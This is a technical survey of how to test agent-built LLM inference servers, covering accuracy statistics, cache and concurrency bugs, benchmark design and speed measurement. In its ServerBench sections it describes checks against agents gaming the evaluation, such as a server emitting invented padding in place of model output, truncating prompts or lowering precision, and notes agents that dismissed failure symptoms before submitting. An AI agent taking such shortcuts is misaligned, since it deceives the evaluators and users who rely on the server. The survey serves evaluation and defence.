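Two benchmarks for agent-built servers rely partly on task accuracy. *InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026) requires a server to reach 95% of the baseline's score, under greedy decoding, on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options. In one run the baseline answered 128 correctly, so the server needed 122 (0.95 · 128 = 121.6).

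Suppose a fault lowers a server's expected score from 128 to 110. If each question is an independent trial with a 22% chance of success, the standard deviation of the score is √(500 · 0.22 · 0.78) ≈ 9.3, and the faulty server reaches 122 about one time in nine. On the same assumption, a faithful server with an expected score of 128 scores below 122 a quarter of the time.

*ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang et al., 2026) uses 20 questions and allows the candidate to answer up to two fewer correctly than the reference. If the reference answers 14 correctly, the candidate needs at least 12 to pass. At that threshold, a server whose true accuracy has dropped from 70% to 50% passes about 25% of the time, while an unchanged server fails 11% of the time.

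These gates screen for large losses, and both benchmarks combine them with other checks. ServerBench, for example, uses the reference to score up to 16 suspicious passages, such as repeated tokens, under teacher forcing. It allows a "log-probability regret" of up to 4.0 per token. If regret means the gap to the reference's top token, as it usually does, a token can pass while being 55 times less likely than the top token. For one of Cooper and colleagues' models, the runner-up was within about 4 nats of the top token at half of all positions, so it would pass at those positions.

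InferenceBench also reports that changing its threshold hardly affects how the agents rank. That is good evidence that the leaderboard, which averages many runs, is reliable, but an engineer deciding whether to deploy one server needs to know the error rates for that server.

### Comparing answers question by question

Both gates give the candidate and the reference the same questions, then compare only the totals. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows how much information this discards. Let b be the number of questions that only the reference gets right, and c the number that only the candidate gets right. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better. If the candidate is no worse, each of the b + c changed results is equally likely to go either way, so b is distributed like the number of heads in b + c tosses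 of a fair coin. This is an exact, one-sided version of McNemar's test (1947).

Two candidates might each score 122 against a baseline of 128. In the first, six results changed, all from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of that would be (1/2)^6 ≈ 1.6%, so it is good evidence of a fault. In the second, 46 results changed, 26 for the worse and 20 for the better. A split at least that uneven in the same direction would happen by chance about 23% of the time. InferenceBench's gate passes both candidates because it uses only the score of 122.

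The number of questions required depends on how many results change. If a share f of results changes, detecting a true accuracy loss of δ four times out of five, with a 5% false alarm rate, takes about

N ≈ 6.2 · f / δ²

questions. With f = 10%, a loss of one percentage point takes about 6,200. Treating the two scores as independent at 50% accuracy would raise that to about 31,000. Kübler and colleagues make the same comparison in terms of the standard error, which the independent analysis overstates by a factor of about 2.2.

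The paper's main example is Llama-3.1-8B with a quantized KV cache and quantized attention computation. Accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points across several datasets, a loss that many evaluators would dismiss as negligible. Under the paired test, the probability of a result at least that bad by chance was 0.000017.

They also recommend dropping questions whose results rarely change, because those take compute without making the test more informative. They could remove almost half of MMLU-Pro while keeping most of the informative questions. This works for rounding and quantization, which mostly affect close decisions. It is riskier for code that may contain bugs, because a damaged cache can corrupt the answer to an easy question as readily as to a hard one.

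The candidate can be less accurate than the reference even when the test finds no significant difference. In the example with 46 changed results, the observed loss is 1.2 percentage points, but the data are compatible with a true loss of up to about 3.4 points. The tester should set the largest acceptable loss in advance and accept the candidate only if the largest loss compatible with the data is below that limit.

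### Faults that evaluations missed in deployed services

In two well-documented cases, ordinary evaluations missed faults in samplers, templates and settings. Neither case involves agent-written code, but agents now write these components too.

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, reports that in December 2024 the company's engineers noticed that their code for Google's TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround. The cause was that some operations ran in bf16 and others in fp32, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. In late August 2025, the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the sampler used an approximate top-k operation that was supposed to be inexact only for unlikely tokens. A compiler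 bug occasionally made its output far off, but only with some batch sizes and model configurations.

The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. The fault also changed depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on September 4. It later switched to exact top-k and accepted a small loss of speed.

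Sorting the logits gives the exact top-k result, so a sampler test can check top-k at every batch size the server uses. In this case, the harness might have needed to run the sampler as compiled for production, not just the function by itself.

Two other bugs overlapped with this one. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. Starting on August 5, it affected about 0.8% of requests, and after a routine load-balancing change it affected 16% in the worst hour.

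Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A fault that misrouted 0.8% of replies could have lowered a benchmark score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted reply had been wrong. If 10% of results change without the fault, detecting that loss takes about 9,700 paired questions.

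The second case concerns companies that serve the open Kimi models. Their developer, Moonshot AI, built *K2 Vendor Verifier* to test tool calls, in which the model asks for an outside function to run and supplies its arguments in a fixed format. The test sends 4,000 requests to each service and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It reports an F1 score, which combines the share of the tested service's tool calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the tested service also made. It also reports the share of calls whose arguments fit the required format.

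Because the test uses random sampling, even repeated runs of the official service don't fully agree. This disagreement is the noise floor for the whole service. Runs of Kimi K2-0905 averaged an F1 score of 84%, with a low of 82.71%, so Moonshot set the threshold at 80%.

In the November 15, 2025 results, 12 of the 14 outside services and engines tested on K2-0905 met that threshold. The other two, Groq and Nebius, scored 69.5% and 50.6%. All of Groq's calls passed the format check, however, while six others, including the standard versions of vLLM and SGLang, had only 72% to 76% valid calls. On the newer K2 Thinking model, 11 of 13 met a threshold of 73%, and valid calls ranged from 83% to 100%. The results are a year old and many of the services have probably changed, so the scores are better evidence of the kinds of fault to expect than of any company's current quality.

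vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such failure. On the first attempt, K2-0905 running on vLLM produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service. vLLM was dropping an option that adds the marker opening the assistant's turn, so the model carried on the user's text instead of answering. In other prompts, an empty message turned into a fragment of code. The parser also discarded calls whose identifiers didn't follow the official pattern. After the Kimi team repaired the template, the F1 score rose to 83.57%, within the official service's own range. A comparison of logits on stored token IDs would have missed all three problems, because they occur before the model receives its tokens or after it has produced them.

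Even then, only 76% of the calls were valid, because the model sometimes called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with an extra component that blocks the tokens for such calls, and vLLM had no equivalent. The remaining gap therefore came from a difference between the two services, not an error in computing the model. A tester who uses a commercial service as the reference has to find out what it adds to the model before treating a difference as a bug.

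Moonshot AI has since broadened the test. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, attributes many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported to wrong decoding settings. The new version therefore runs its benchmarks only after confirming that a service enforces the required temperature and top-p. The benchmarks include competition math with replies of up to 98,304 tokens, chosen to expose KV cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full sequence takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

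## Testing a complete server under concurrent load

A server can pass every test described so far and still fail in production. Most of those tests send one prompt at a time, so each request has the cache to itself and finishes before the next arrives. Production requests share batches, cached prefixes and memory, and they trigger code that a lone request never reaches. When memory runs short, for example, a server may evict cached prefixes or preempt a request (pause it, release its GPU memory and resume it later).

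A server under concurrent load can preempt requests often. In a load test from *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026), the server preempted 157 of 600 requests, 118 of them at least twice. A harness that sent the same requests one at a time would probably have caused no preemptions.

More than 35% of bugs in inference engines cause something other than a crash, according to Liu, Zhong and colleagues' *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), as cited in Zhao, Zhao and colleagues' *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026).

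### How requests interfere through the cache

A paged KV cache works much like an operating system's memory allocator. The server reserves one large region of GPU memory and divides it into blocks, each with room for the keys and values of a fixed number of tokens (16 in vLLM). A block table lists the blocks that hold each request's keys and values. A reference count records how many requests are using each block, and the server should reassign a block only when its count reaches zero.

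Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KVGuard*, collected 29 bugs in this bookkeeping from the patch histories of vLLM and SGLang. One SGLang bug works like this:

1. Request A finishes. The server keeps the block that holds A's opening text so that later requests can reuse it.
2. The server doesn't count the prefix cache as a user of that block, so it marks the block as free.
3. Request B receives the block and writes its own keys and values into it.
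4. Request C begins with the same text as A. The prefix cache sends it to the block, and C reads B's data.

Every access stays inside the reserved region, so nothing crashes and ordinary memory checkers report no error. A and B get correct replies, and so would C if it ran alone.

To save launch time, vLLM replays CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations, at fixed batch sizes. If too few requests are running, it fills the batch with padding rows. A bug could leave old addresses in those rows after vLLM processed a prompt in chunks, and the padding then overwrote the cache of live requests. When Cheong and colleagues reproduced the bug, 30 of 64 outputs differed from those of the fixed version.

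Outputs that change under concurrent load can still look normal. Zhao and colleagues found a cache bug that made a model give fluent but wrong answers to math problems when a particular kind of request ran at the same time. When they replaced the interfering prompt with unrelated text, the wrong answers stayed bit-for-bit identical, so searching them for words from the other user's prompt would not have revealed the bug.

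### Comparing a request under load with the same request run alone

The most useful reference for a loaded server is the same server with nothing else to do. This comparison avoids differences between two implementations, so whatever changes must come from load, cache state or timing. The procedure has four steps:

1. Restart the server and send each test prompt by itself under greedy decoding. Save the tokens and the top log-probabilities.
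2. Send the same prompts as part of overlapping traffic, and record the time of every request, cancellation and disconnection.
3. Compare each reply with its solo version and find the first token that differs.
4. Replay the recorded traffic to check whether the difference recurs.

In deterministic mode, any changed bit is a failure. Without it, rounding that depends on the batch will change some tokens, so the tester needs the triage rule for near-ties. GRIEF, Zhao and colleagues' testing tool, applies such a rule automatically. It replays a suspicious request under controlled conditions and finds the first token that changed. If the original token is still among the replay's top candidates, and its log-probability is within a set tolerance of the new token's, GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near-tie.

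A control run alongside normal requests also helps distinguish a bug from ordinary batching noise. For the math problems, Zhao and colleagues ran each prompt alone, beside a normal request, and beside the request that triggered the bug, ten times each. The answers stayed stable beside a normal request, so batching noise could not explain the errors.

The solo run must also start from a known cache state. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports tests on llama.cpp and vLLM with one request at a time. With prefix reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token and log-probability in all ten configurations. With reuse on, some multi-turn tool-use sessions took a different course. For Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, 37.4% of sessions with 16-bit weights and 82.5% of those with 4-bit weights diverged from the uncached version. Cached runs still matched each other exactly when the cache started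 in the same state.

The tester should therefore save two solo replies for each prompt, one with a cold cache and one with a warm cache, and compare the reply produced under load with the one that matches its cache state. The tester should confirm that state from the server's reported number of cached tokens, because llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache returned "success" in these tests but left the cached data in place.

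### A test for each path

Each row of the table covers a path that isolated prompts tend to miss. In every case, the reply should match the reply to the same prompt sent alone, allowing for near-ties. The last column gives a further condition to check.

| Path | What the tester does | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed batch sizes | Runs a request beside short and long neighbors, with batches just below, at and above each CUDA graph size | Padding rows write to no live request's cache |
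| Admission limits | Sends prompts just below, at and above every length threshold, to an idle server and a busy one | Every permitted prompt eventually starts, and a longer one gets an error |
| Repeated prefixes | Sends the same long opening several times, in sequence and at once, with different endings | The server reports cached tokens, so the reuse really happened |
| Eviction and preemption | Shrinks the KV cache until the server has to evict and preempt | Counters confirm that both happened |
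| Cancelled requests | Disconnects during waiting, prefill, decode and cache transfers | Other requests continue, and memory not kept for reuse becomes free |
| Natural stopping | Uses prompts whose solo replies end by themselves or at a stop string, under load and after long contexts | Nothing follows the stop |
| Streaming | Collects the pieces of many simultaneous replies | The joined pieces equal the full reply, and the token count is right |
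| Cold restart | Rebuilds the server from its submitted files on a clean machine and sends requests at once | The server needs no files or cached data left over from development |

Some bugs appear only when several of these paths overlap. GRIEF crashed SGLang with a 53-event sequence that combined a nearly full cache, prompts of mixed lengths and a burst of requests for different LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialize a model). The server handled each condition on its own, but together they made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the set in memory.

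The server kept answering other requests normally for a while before it crashed, so its log didn't show the cause. The cause was visible in the recorded traffic, and replaying that traffic on a fresh server reproduced the crash in about ten seconds. Testers should therefore keep the traffic and its timing from every failed run, along with the prompts.

There are too many such combinations to write by hand, so GRIEF starts from a sequence of timed requests and changes it at random. It shifts the timing, adds or removes cancellations, and splices sequences together, for example to fill the cache just before a burst of requests. It keeps the sequences that put the server into unusual states and changes those further. In eight-hour runs on vLLM and SGLang with a half-billion-parameter model, GRIEF found 15 potential faults. Developers have confirmed ten, seven of which corrupted state or broke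 the isolation between requests.

The harness also needs a time limit, because a stalled request produces no output to compare. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, eight clients using vLLM normally received their first token in about 12 milliseconds. A ninth client then sent a series of valid but troublesome requests for 47 minutes. During that time, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no error and recovered once the ninth client stopped.

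### Finding cache faults that don't change the output

Most of the 29 cache bugs that Cheong and colleagues replayed caused no visible symptom. For example, one let a batch start before the server had prepared its block table, but every reply still matched the fixed version's. A slightly different delay might have caused a mismatch.

Their tool, KVGuard, looks for the illegal access itself. For every block, it keeps a small record of which requests may read or write it and which entries contain data written since the server last assigned the block. It checks these records at five points: when the server assigns, shares or frees a block, when it builds the block table, when it copies the table to the GPU, when a kernel looks up an address, and when a kernel reads or writes the cache. In the SGLang example above, KVGuard would report an error at step 3, when the server assigns the block to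 request B, before B overwrites the cached data.

KVGuard detected all 29 bugs and reported nothing on the fixed versions. The eight new bugs it found in vLLM and SGLang are better evidence that it works, because Cheong and colleagues already knew about the 29. In one, the server released the memory of a cancelled request while another machine was still copying from it. In another, a request near the context limit waited forever even though blocks were free. Two of the new bugs have no effect now because the kernels ignore the bad entries, but an agent could later replace those kernels with ones that use them.

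Checking reference counts alone is not enough, because KVGuard caught 23 of the 37 bugs only at the GPU's copy of the block table or later, where counts of assigned and freed blocks look normal.

For a 14-billion-parameter model, KVGuard's checks increased the time per output token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. For a 1-billion-parameter model with long prompts, that time was up to 10.8 times as long with the checks, which is tolerable in a test. Connecting the checks to an agent-written server's particular allocator, block table and kernels is a larger obstacle. KVGuard also doesn't detect a prefix cache that treats two different texts as identical, so the comparison with solo runs is still necessary.

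Once testers know a reply is wrong, they have to find the cause. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) studied 70 resolved bugs in vLLM and SGLang that had degraded output without an error message. The largest group, 30.6%, came from the engine's own logic. Model definitions accounted for 25.5%, kernels for 24.5% and numerical precision for 19.4%. In over 60% of cases, developers narrowed down the cause by switching settings on and off. For a fault that appears only under load, testers can turn off prefix caching, CUDA graphs and speculative decoding one at a time while replaying the same traffic.

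If the fault seems to lie in the model code or a kernel, Gu and colleagues' system can compare intermediate values with those of a reference implementation. For each component it computes

R = ‖candidate − exact‖ / ‖reference − exact‖,

where "exact" is the reference run in full precision and the other two runs use the same low precision. A ratio near 1 means that the candidate is about as far from the exact result as the reference's own rounding error. The system looks for the earliest component at which R rises and stays high. On a set of real bugs, it identified the cause on the first attempt 80% of the time. It isn't designed for faults in scheduling or caching.

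### How ServerBench tests a complete server

ServerBench, released in November 2026 by Zhong and colleagues, applies many of these ideas to servers that agents write from a minimal starting point. Each agent receives a small Transformers server that processes one request at a time. The agent has eight hours, without internet access, to turn it into a server for one model, one or two GPUs and one workload. The agent also decides how many user sessions the server should handle at once. The score is the value of the tokens served, at fixed prices, divided by the cost of the GPUs. Only requests that meet limits on TTFT and TPOT count, and a server that fails verification gets no score.

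ServerBench builds its workload from recorded coding-agent sessions, in which each turn resends a growing context and some turns start several subagents in parallel. It replaces the original text but keeps the lengths, the shared prefixes and the order of events. A turn begins only after the server has answered the requests it depends on and the recorded delay has passed. Long and short requests therefore overlap, and the server has to keep or rebuild each session's cached state, both of which independent prompts of equal length would barely test.

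When the eight hours are over, ServerBench rebuilds the server in a fresh deployment and runs a 30-minute replay with sessions that the agent did not use in development. Agents know how the benchmark measures performance, but not the details of the correctness tests. Those tests check that:

- the server processed each prompt in full and produced the required number of tokens;
- the streamed text agrees with the token IDs and the client's count;
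- replies stop naturally when they should;
- answers to the held-out questions are nearly as accurate as the reference's;
- suspicious passages are plausible output for the model.

The check on suspicious passages addresses a problem caused by the replay, which turns off stopping at the end-of-text token to reproduce the recorded reply lengths. A faithful server then has to continue past the natural end of a reply, where the model may start to repeat itself. A server that skipped the model and output invented tokens could produce similar text.

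Scoring up to 16 such passages with the reference, at the earlier tolerance of 4.0 per token, helps distinguish real repetition from invented padding. If the model tends to repeat itself at that point, the reference gives the repeated tokens a high probability and they pass. Invented padding will usually score much lower. The timed replay runs with stopping turned off, so ServerBench tests stopping with separate requests.

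Finally, a review agent and human reviewers read the code and the record of the coding agent's actions, looking for prohibited shortcuts such as cutting prompts short or lowering precision. They can reject a server that passed the automated tests, or accept one that failed if they find it met the requirements.

Zhong and colleagues tested 11 agents on three combinations of model and hardware. Of the 33 resulting servers, 22 passed verification, and 13 of those scored higher than both vLLM and SGLang. Claude Sonnet 5.5 achieved the best result relative to the baseline with a server for a small Gemma model that delivered 4.87 times as much value per dollar as vLLM. Six agents passed on all three combinations, and two passed on none. Agents could repeat a run once if the run failed in a clearly anomalous way, so the pass rate for single attempts may be slightly below 22 in 33.

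### Three faults that short tests missed

The agent Qwen3.8-Max-0902 wrote a server whose admission rule, which decides when a waiting request may start, could block a request forever. Prefill for a long prompt slows decoding for other requests, so the agent tightened the rule. It tested the change with one short prompt and a replay in which 11 requests finished. But the new rule never admitted prompts of certain permitted lengths, even after all other requests had finished. The final evaluation included a prompt of one such length, 315,000 tokens, and the server stalled.

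Finding this fault takes little compute if the tester can call the admission rule without running the model. A short program can then try every permitted length against an empty server and list those the rule never accepts.

Kimi K3's server crashed when it stored the same prefix twice. A replay during development had exposed an exception in the prefix cache and a numerical error. The agent fixed the numerical error, restarted the engine and sent one long prompt, which worked. But a fresh engine has an empty cache, so this test stored the prefix only once. In a separate check of the submitted code, the first insertion succeeded and the second crashed. The same exception appeared in the final evaluation. Sending the long prompt twice without restarting would have exposed the bug.

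Claude Opus 5.5 caught a fault in the server it had written for the Gemma model. The server could preempt requests and restore their cached state later, but this code would rarely run with a large cache. The agent therefore reduced the cache size to force preemption, and some outputs became invalid because the server was reading cache memory that it had never written.

Unused cache slots can contain NaN, and an attention weight of zero doesn't cancel it, because 0 × NaN is NaN. One NaN in an unused slot can therefore corrupt the whole weighted sum. The agent changed the server to ignore invalid slots when loading the cache, to fill new cache memory with zeros, and to choose the top token safely even if a logit is NaN. It then filled the unused slots with NaN to confirm that they no longer affected the result, forced preemption again, and compared the resumed replies with those from isolated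 runs.

Zhong and colleagues later repeated the test with the smaller cache. The server passed none of the three runs without the repair and all three runs with it. Six runs are few, but if the repair made no difference, all three passes would come from the repaired server only one time in 20. The bug was older than the preemption code, so it was already in the server when earlier tests passed.

Only five of the 33 submissions had a recorded check of natural stopping under load or with a long context on the final version of the code. But eight of the 11 servers that failed had shown a related symptom before submission, so a lack of tests doesn't explain all the failures. Some agents dismissed the symptom or didn't investigate it, and others fixed the fault but reintroduced it in a later edit.

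### Which tests agents fail in SWE-Serve

SWE-Serve, released in September 2026, gives a more detailed picture of where agents go wrong, because each of its 53 tasks involves changing an existing engine and has its own hidden tests. Williams and colleagues divide these into tests for the new behavior and regression tests, which must pass both before and after the change. Before admitting a task, they confirmed that the original code failed every new-behavior test and that a known solution passed all the tests. They also used agents to look for incomplete solutions that passed and valid ones that failed. Although specialists wrote the tests, one review of 54 candidate tasks found that 27 needed changes to their tests or to the way the tests ran.

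The average pass rate for a single attempt ranged from 35% for the weakest model to 75% for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two models solved 70% and 68% of tasks on all three attempts. In 65% of the failures with test results, the patch passed only some of the tests for new behavior but passed every regression test, so an old test suite would not have caught the failure.

Pass rates also depended on the kind of work:

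| Tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Kernels, quantization and performance | 74.6% |
| Support for new models and backends | 42.9% |
| Tests cover one part of the engine, such as scheduling | 69.0% |
| Tests cover several parts | 47.7% |

The pass rate on GPU tasks was 20.8 percentage points lower when the tests required state to persist between operations, and 29.0 points lower when they required overlapping operations to work together. Both comparisons cover nine of the models.

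Only six tasks explicitly test overlapping operations. Five of them include end-to-end tests on a live server, and 39 of the 165 patches for those five tasks (24%) passed, compared with 54% for the other 14 tasks with end-to-end tests. One of the hardest of the five combines speculative decoding with streaming sessions, where the server must keep the right cached tokens from one turn to the next, and three of 33 patches passed. On another, which concerns data shared between overlapping steps of speculative decoding, 18 of 33 patches passed every other test but failed on the live server.

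Six tasks are too few to establish that concurrency caused the difference, since those tasks may be harder in other ways. However, there is some evidence that the difficulty is specific to GPU serving. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of general software tasks, the same nine models did almost as well when the tests involved persistent state or concurrency as when they did not.

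## Measuring speed and choosing the baseline

Once a candidate has passed the correctness tests, the tester has to measure its speed and choose a baseline to compare it with. A speedup is a ratio of two measurements, so an error in either one distorts it. The choice of baseline can matter even more. In one benchmark, the best agent's servers were eight times as fast as one baseline but slower than another.

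### Timing a single kernel

A program on the CPU launches a GPU kernel by adding it to a queue, then carries on without waiting. If a harness reads the clock just before and after the call, it measures only the launch, which takes a few microseconds however long the kernel runs. To time the kernel itself, the harness has to either make the CPU wait until the GPU has finished (synchronization) or place timestamps in the GPU's queue on either side of the kernel.

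A GPU can run work from several queues, called streams, at once. Stanford Scaling Intelligence warns that a kernel running in one stream while the harness times another will seem much faster than it is. Synchronizing the whole GPU before each clock reading prevents this.

The first few runs are often slow because the software is still compiling code, trying out settings or reserving memory, so the harness should run the kernel several times before it starts timing. Servers need a warm-up too. When Kamahori and colleagues ran SGLang on AMD's MI300A, it built some attention kernels only on first use, which delayed the first real request by about 105 seconds. The tester should report such delays separately, because users will notice them after every restart.

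Cache state also affects the result. An H100 keeps recently used data in a 50 MB cache that is much faster than its main memory. If a harness times the same 20 MB input repeatedly, the kernel may read all of it from the cache. A server's model is far too large to fit in the cache, so the weights come from main memory at every decode step. Overwriting the cache between timed runs imitates this. But the preceding kernel has often just written the activations to the cache, so the tester should also time the kernel inside the full model.

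GPUs lower their clock speed when they get hot or reach their power limit. If a harness times the baseline for a minute and then the candidate, the candidate may run at a lower clock speed. The tester can lock the clock speed or alternate runs of the two kernels so that any drift affects both. The inputs should also hold realistic values, since multiplying zeros takes less power than multiplying random numbers and lets the chip keep a higher clock speed.

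For very short kernels, launch overhead can make up most of the measured time. Suppose the old kernel runs for 8 microseconds, the new one for 2, and each launch adds 5. The harness measures 13 and 7 microseconds, a speedup of 1.9 instead of 4. Stanford Scaling Intelligence found dozens of KernelBench tasks in this range and resized them to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Enlarging the input doesn't help if the server will use small shapes, as it often does during decode. In that case, the harness can record many launches in a CUDA graph and divide the total time by the number of launches.

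The tester can then check whether the measured time is physically possible. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. In bf16, an H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second, so the kernel needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the three matrices to or from main memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. The larger figure is the limit, so a time below 0.14 milliseconds means that the timer missed some of the work or the kernel skipped it.

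A useful report gives the median time for each shape, the spread across runs, the GPU model, the clock setting, the cache state and the software versions. It should also include the speedup for the whole model, which is usually much smaller than the speedup for the kernel. If a kernel accounts for 20% of a decode step and becomes twice as fast, the step takes 90% of its former time, a speedup of 1.11x.

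### What to measure on a server

A test client calculates TTFT and TPOT from the times at which it sends a request and receives the tokens. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, notes that client-side times include the network round trip, while server-side times exclude external network delay. Either place of measurement is acceptable if the tester uses the same one for both systems.

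TPOT is an average, so it can hide a pause. Suppose a reply has 101 tokens, and 99 of the gaps between them last 10 milliseconds while one lasts a full second. The TPOT is 19.9 milliseconds, which looks fine, but the user saw the text freeze. Inter-token latency records each gap separately, so it reveals the pause. With speculative decoding, a server may send several tokens in one piece. The gap between pieces is then no longer the time per token, so the client should count the tokens in each piece.

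Averages over requests can hide slow ones in the same way, so testers report percentiles. The 99th percentile (p99) of TTFT is the time within which 99% of requests receive their first token. Measuring it takes more requests than many tests send. *InferenceBench* reports p99 latencies for a test with 64 requests. The chance that none of 64 independent requests is among the slowest 1% is 0.99^64, or 53%, so more than half of such tests would include no request that slow. If 299 independent requests all stay within a limit, the tester can be 95% confident that the true p99 does too.

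Throughput measurements need a latency limit, because a server can usually complete more work by making everyone wait longer. For the Qwen3.5 server, Kamahori and colleagues measured goodput, the number of tokens per second in responses that met the latency limits. They required a 95th-percentile TTFT of at most 10 seconds and a TPOT of at most 250 milliseconds, and a run failed if any response was dropped, empty or truncated. They raised the load from 1 to 192 chat sessions and took each server's best result. SGLang did best at 48 sessions and the agent-built server at 96, so a comparison at a single load would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

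The limits can decide which server wins. ServerBench, by Zhong and colleagues, compares two servers for the model Qwen3.5-9B, scoring each by the value of the tokens it delivers on time per dollar of GPU cost. Claude Sonnet 5.5's server produced $6.42 of tokens per dollar and Claude Opus 5.5's produced $5.56. But only 68% of the Sonnet server's value came from requests that met the limits, compared with 79% of the Opus server's, so the Opus server scored slightly higher, 4.40 to 4.34.

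### Load that waits for responses and load that doesn't

In an open-loop test, requests arrive on a schedule, whether or not the server has answered earlier ones. Testers often use Poisson arrivals, which imitate many independent users and produce occasional random clusters. In a closed-loop test, a fixed number of clients each wait for a reply before sending the next request, so a slow server receives less work.

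The difference is largest when something goes wrong. Suppose a server normally answers 10 requests per second and freezes once for 10 seconds during a test of 1,000 requests. In an open-loop test, 100 requests arrive during the freeze, so at least 10% are slow and p99 rises by many seconds. In a closed-loop test with four clients, the freeze delays only the four requests in progress, or 0.4% of the total, so p99 hardly changes.

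A cap on the number of simultaneous requests can turn an open-loop test into a closed-loop one. NVIDIA's load generator AIPerf waits until a request is due and then, if the tester has set a cap, waits for a free slot before sending it. A timer that starts when the client sends the request excludes that second wait, so the tester should measure from the scheduled time.

InferenceBench's high-load scenario has this problem. One of its three traffic patterns sends 32 requests per second at random times, with at most 32 in progress, and another sends 16 per second at regular intervals, with at most 16 in progress. To keep up with either pattern, a server would have to finish each request in about one second. Replies average about 920 tokens, which leaves 1.1 milliseconds per token. The fastest servers in the study needed more than 2 milliseconds per token even when handling a single request.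 Servers were therefore almost always at the limit on requests in progress, so the scenario barely measures how they cope with random arrivals.

A public service with thousands of unrelated users has close to open-loop load, while a coding agent creates closed-loop load because it waits for each answer before continuing. Zhong and colleagues replay agent sessions in a closed loop for that reason, and acknowledge that their results may not apply to open-loop load. Real traffic can also be burstier than a Poisson process. NVIDIA's *Arrival Patterns* describes an AIPerf option that generates such bursts.

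### MLPerf as a standard

MLPerf Inference, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the best-established set of rules for such measurements. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* cites results from version 6.1, the September 2026 round. Its scenarios cover different kinds of load. The offline scenario makes all the work available at once and measures token throughput. In the single-stream scenario, as Xilinx's *Performance* explains, the client sends each request only after the previous one has finished. The server and interactive scenarios use Poisson arrivals and measure the throughput a submission reaches while keeping 99th-percentile latencies below fixed limits.

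| Model and scenario | TTFT limit | TPOT limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2 s | 80 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 6 s | 175 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B, interactive | 0.5 s | 30 ms |

The DeepSeek-R1 limits come from MLCommons (2026) and applied in version 6.0. MLCommons set the limits for the 405B and 8B models when it introduced those tests in earlier rounds. For the 405B model, submissions in the closed division, which has the stricter rules, must also reach 99% of the 16-bit reference's accuracy.

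A run must last a minimum time and complete a minimum number of requests. A statistical check also tests whether the run has enough requests to support a claim about the percentile. The sample output in AMD's guide to reproducing its version 6.0 results lists each of these conditions beside the throughput, and a tester can copy that format for an agent-written server.

The rules also restrict speculative decoding, because its speed depends on how often the full model accepts the drafts. For the interactive DeepSeek-R1 test, submitters must use the model's official draft component with three draft steps. They may not retrain or quantize it, or manipulate the acceptance rate.

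MLCommons has since added MLPerf Endpoints, which covers AI agents as well. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports a more than tenfold gain in agentic throughput per watt over NVIDIA's previous generation. The comparison is between whole platforms, including their chips, so it doesn't show how much new software would gain on existing hardware.

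### The limit set by memory bandwidth

A server's decode speed has a physical limit that takes one division to calculate. To produce a token, the GPU has to read nearly all the model's weights from its main memory. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the model in InferenceBench's main test, has 7.25 billion parameters. At two bytes each, that is 14.5 GB. An H100 reads at most 3.35 TB per second, so one decode step takes at least

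14.5 GB / 3.35 TB/s ≈ 4.3 ms,

and a single user can receive at most about 230 tokens per second. The exact minimum time is about 2% shorter, which raises the maximum to about 235 tokens per second, because each step reads only one row of the table that turns input tokens into vectors.

With several requests in the batch, the GPU reads the weights once for all of them but also reads each request's KV cache. The general formula is

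step time ≥ (W + B · n · k) / bandwidth,

where W is the size of the weights, B the number of requests, n the tokens of context per request and k the cache size per token, which is 128 KiB for this model. The table leaves out the cache for single requests, where it is small, and the cost of producing drafts.

| Setting | Shortest step | Shortest time per token for one user | Most tokens per second in total |
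|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, one request | 4.3 ms | 4.3 ms | 230 |
| 8-bit weights, one request | 2.2 ms | 2.2 ms | 460 |
| 4-bit weights, one request | 1.1 ms | 1.1 ms | 920 |
| 16-bit weights, 64 requests with 2,000 tokens each | 9.3 ms | 9.3 ms | 6,900 |
| 16-bit weights, one request, 2.5 tokens per step through speculation | 4.3 ms | 1.7 ms | 580 |

Quantization shortens each step. Batching raises total output but doesn't speed up any one user's reply. Speculative decoding leaves the step time unchanged but produces more than one token per step. With three draft tokens, a step yields at most four tokens, so a server with 16-bit weights can't average less than 1.1 milliseconds per token.

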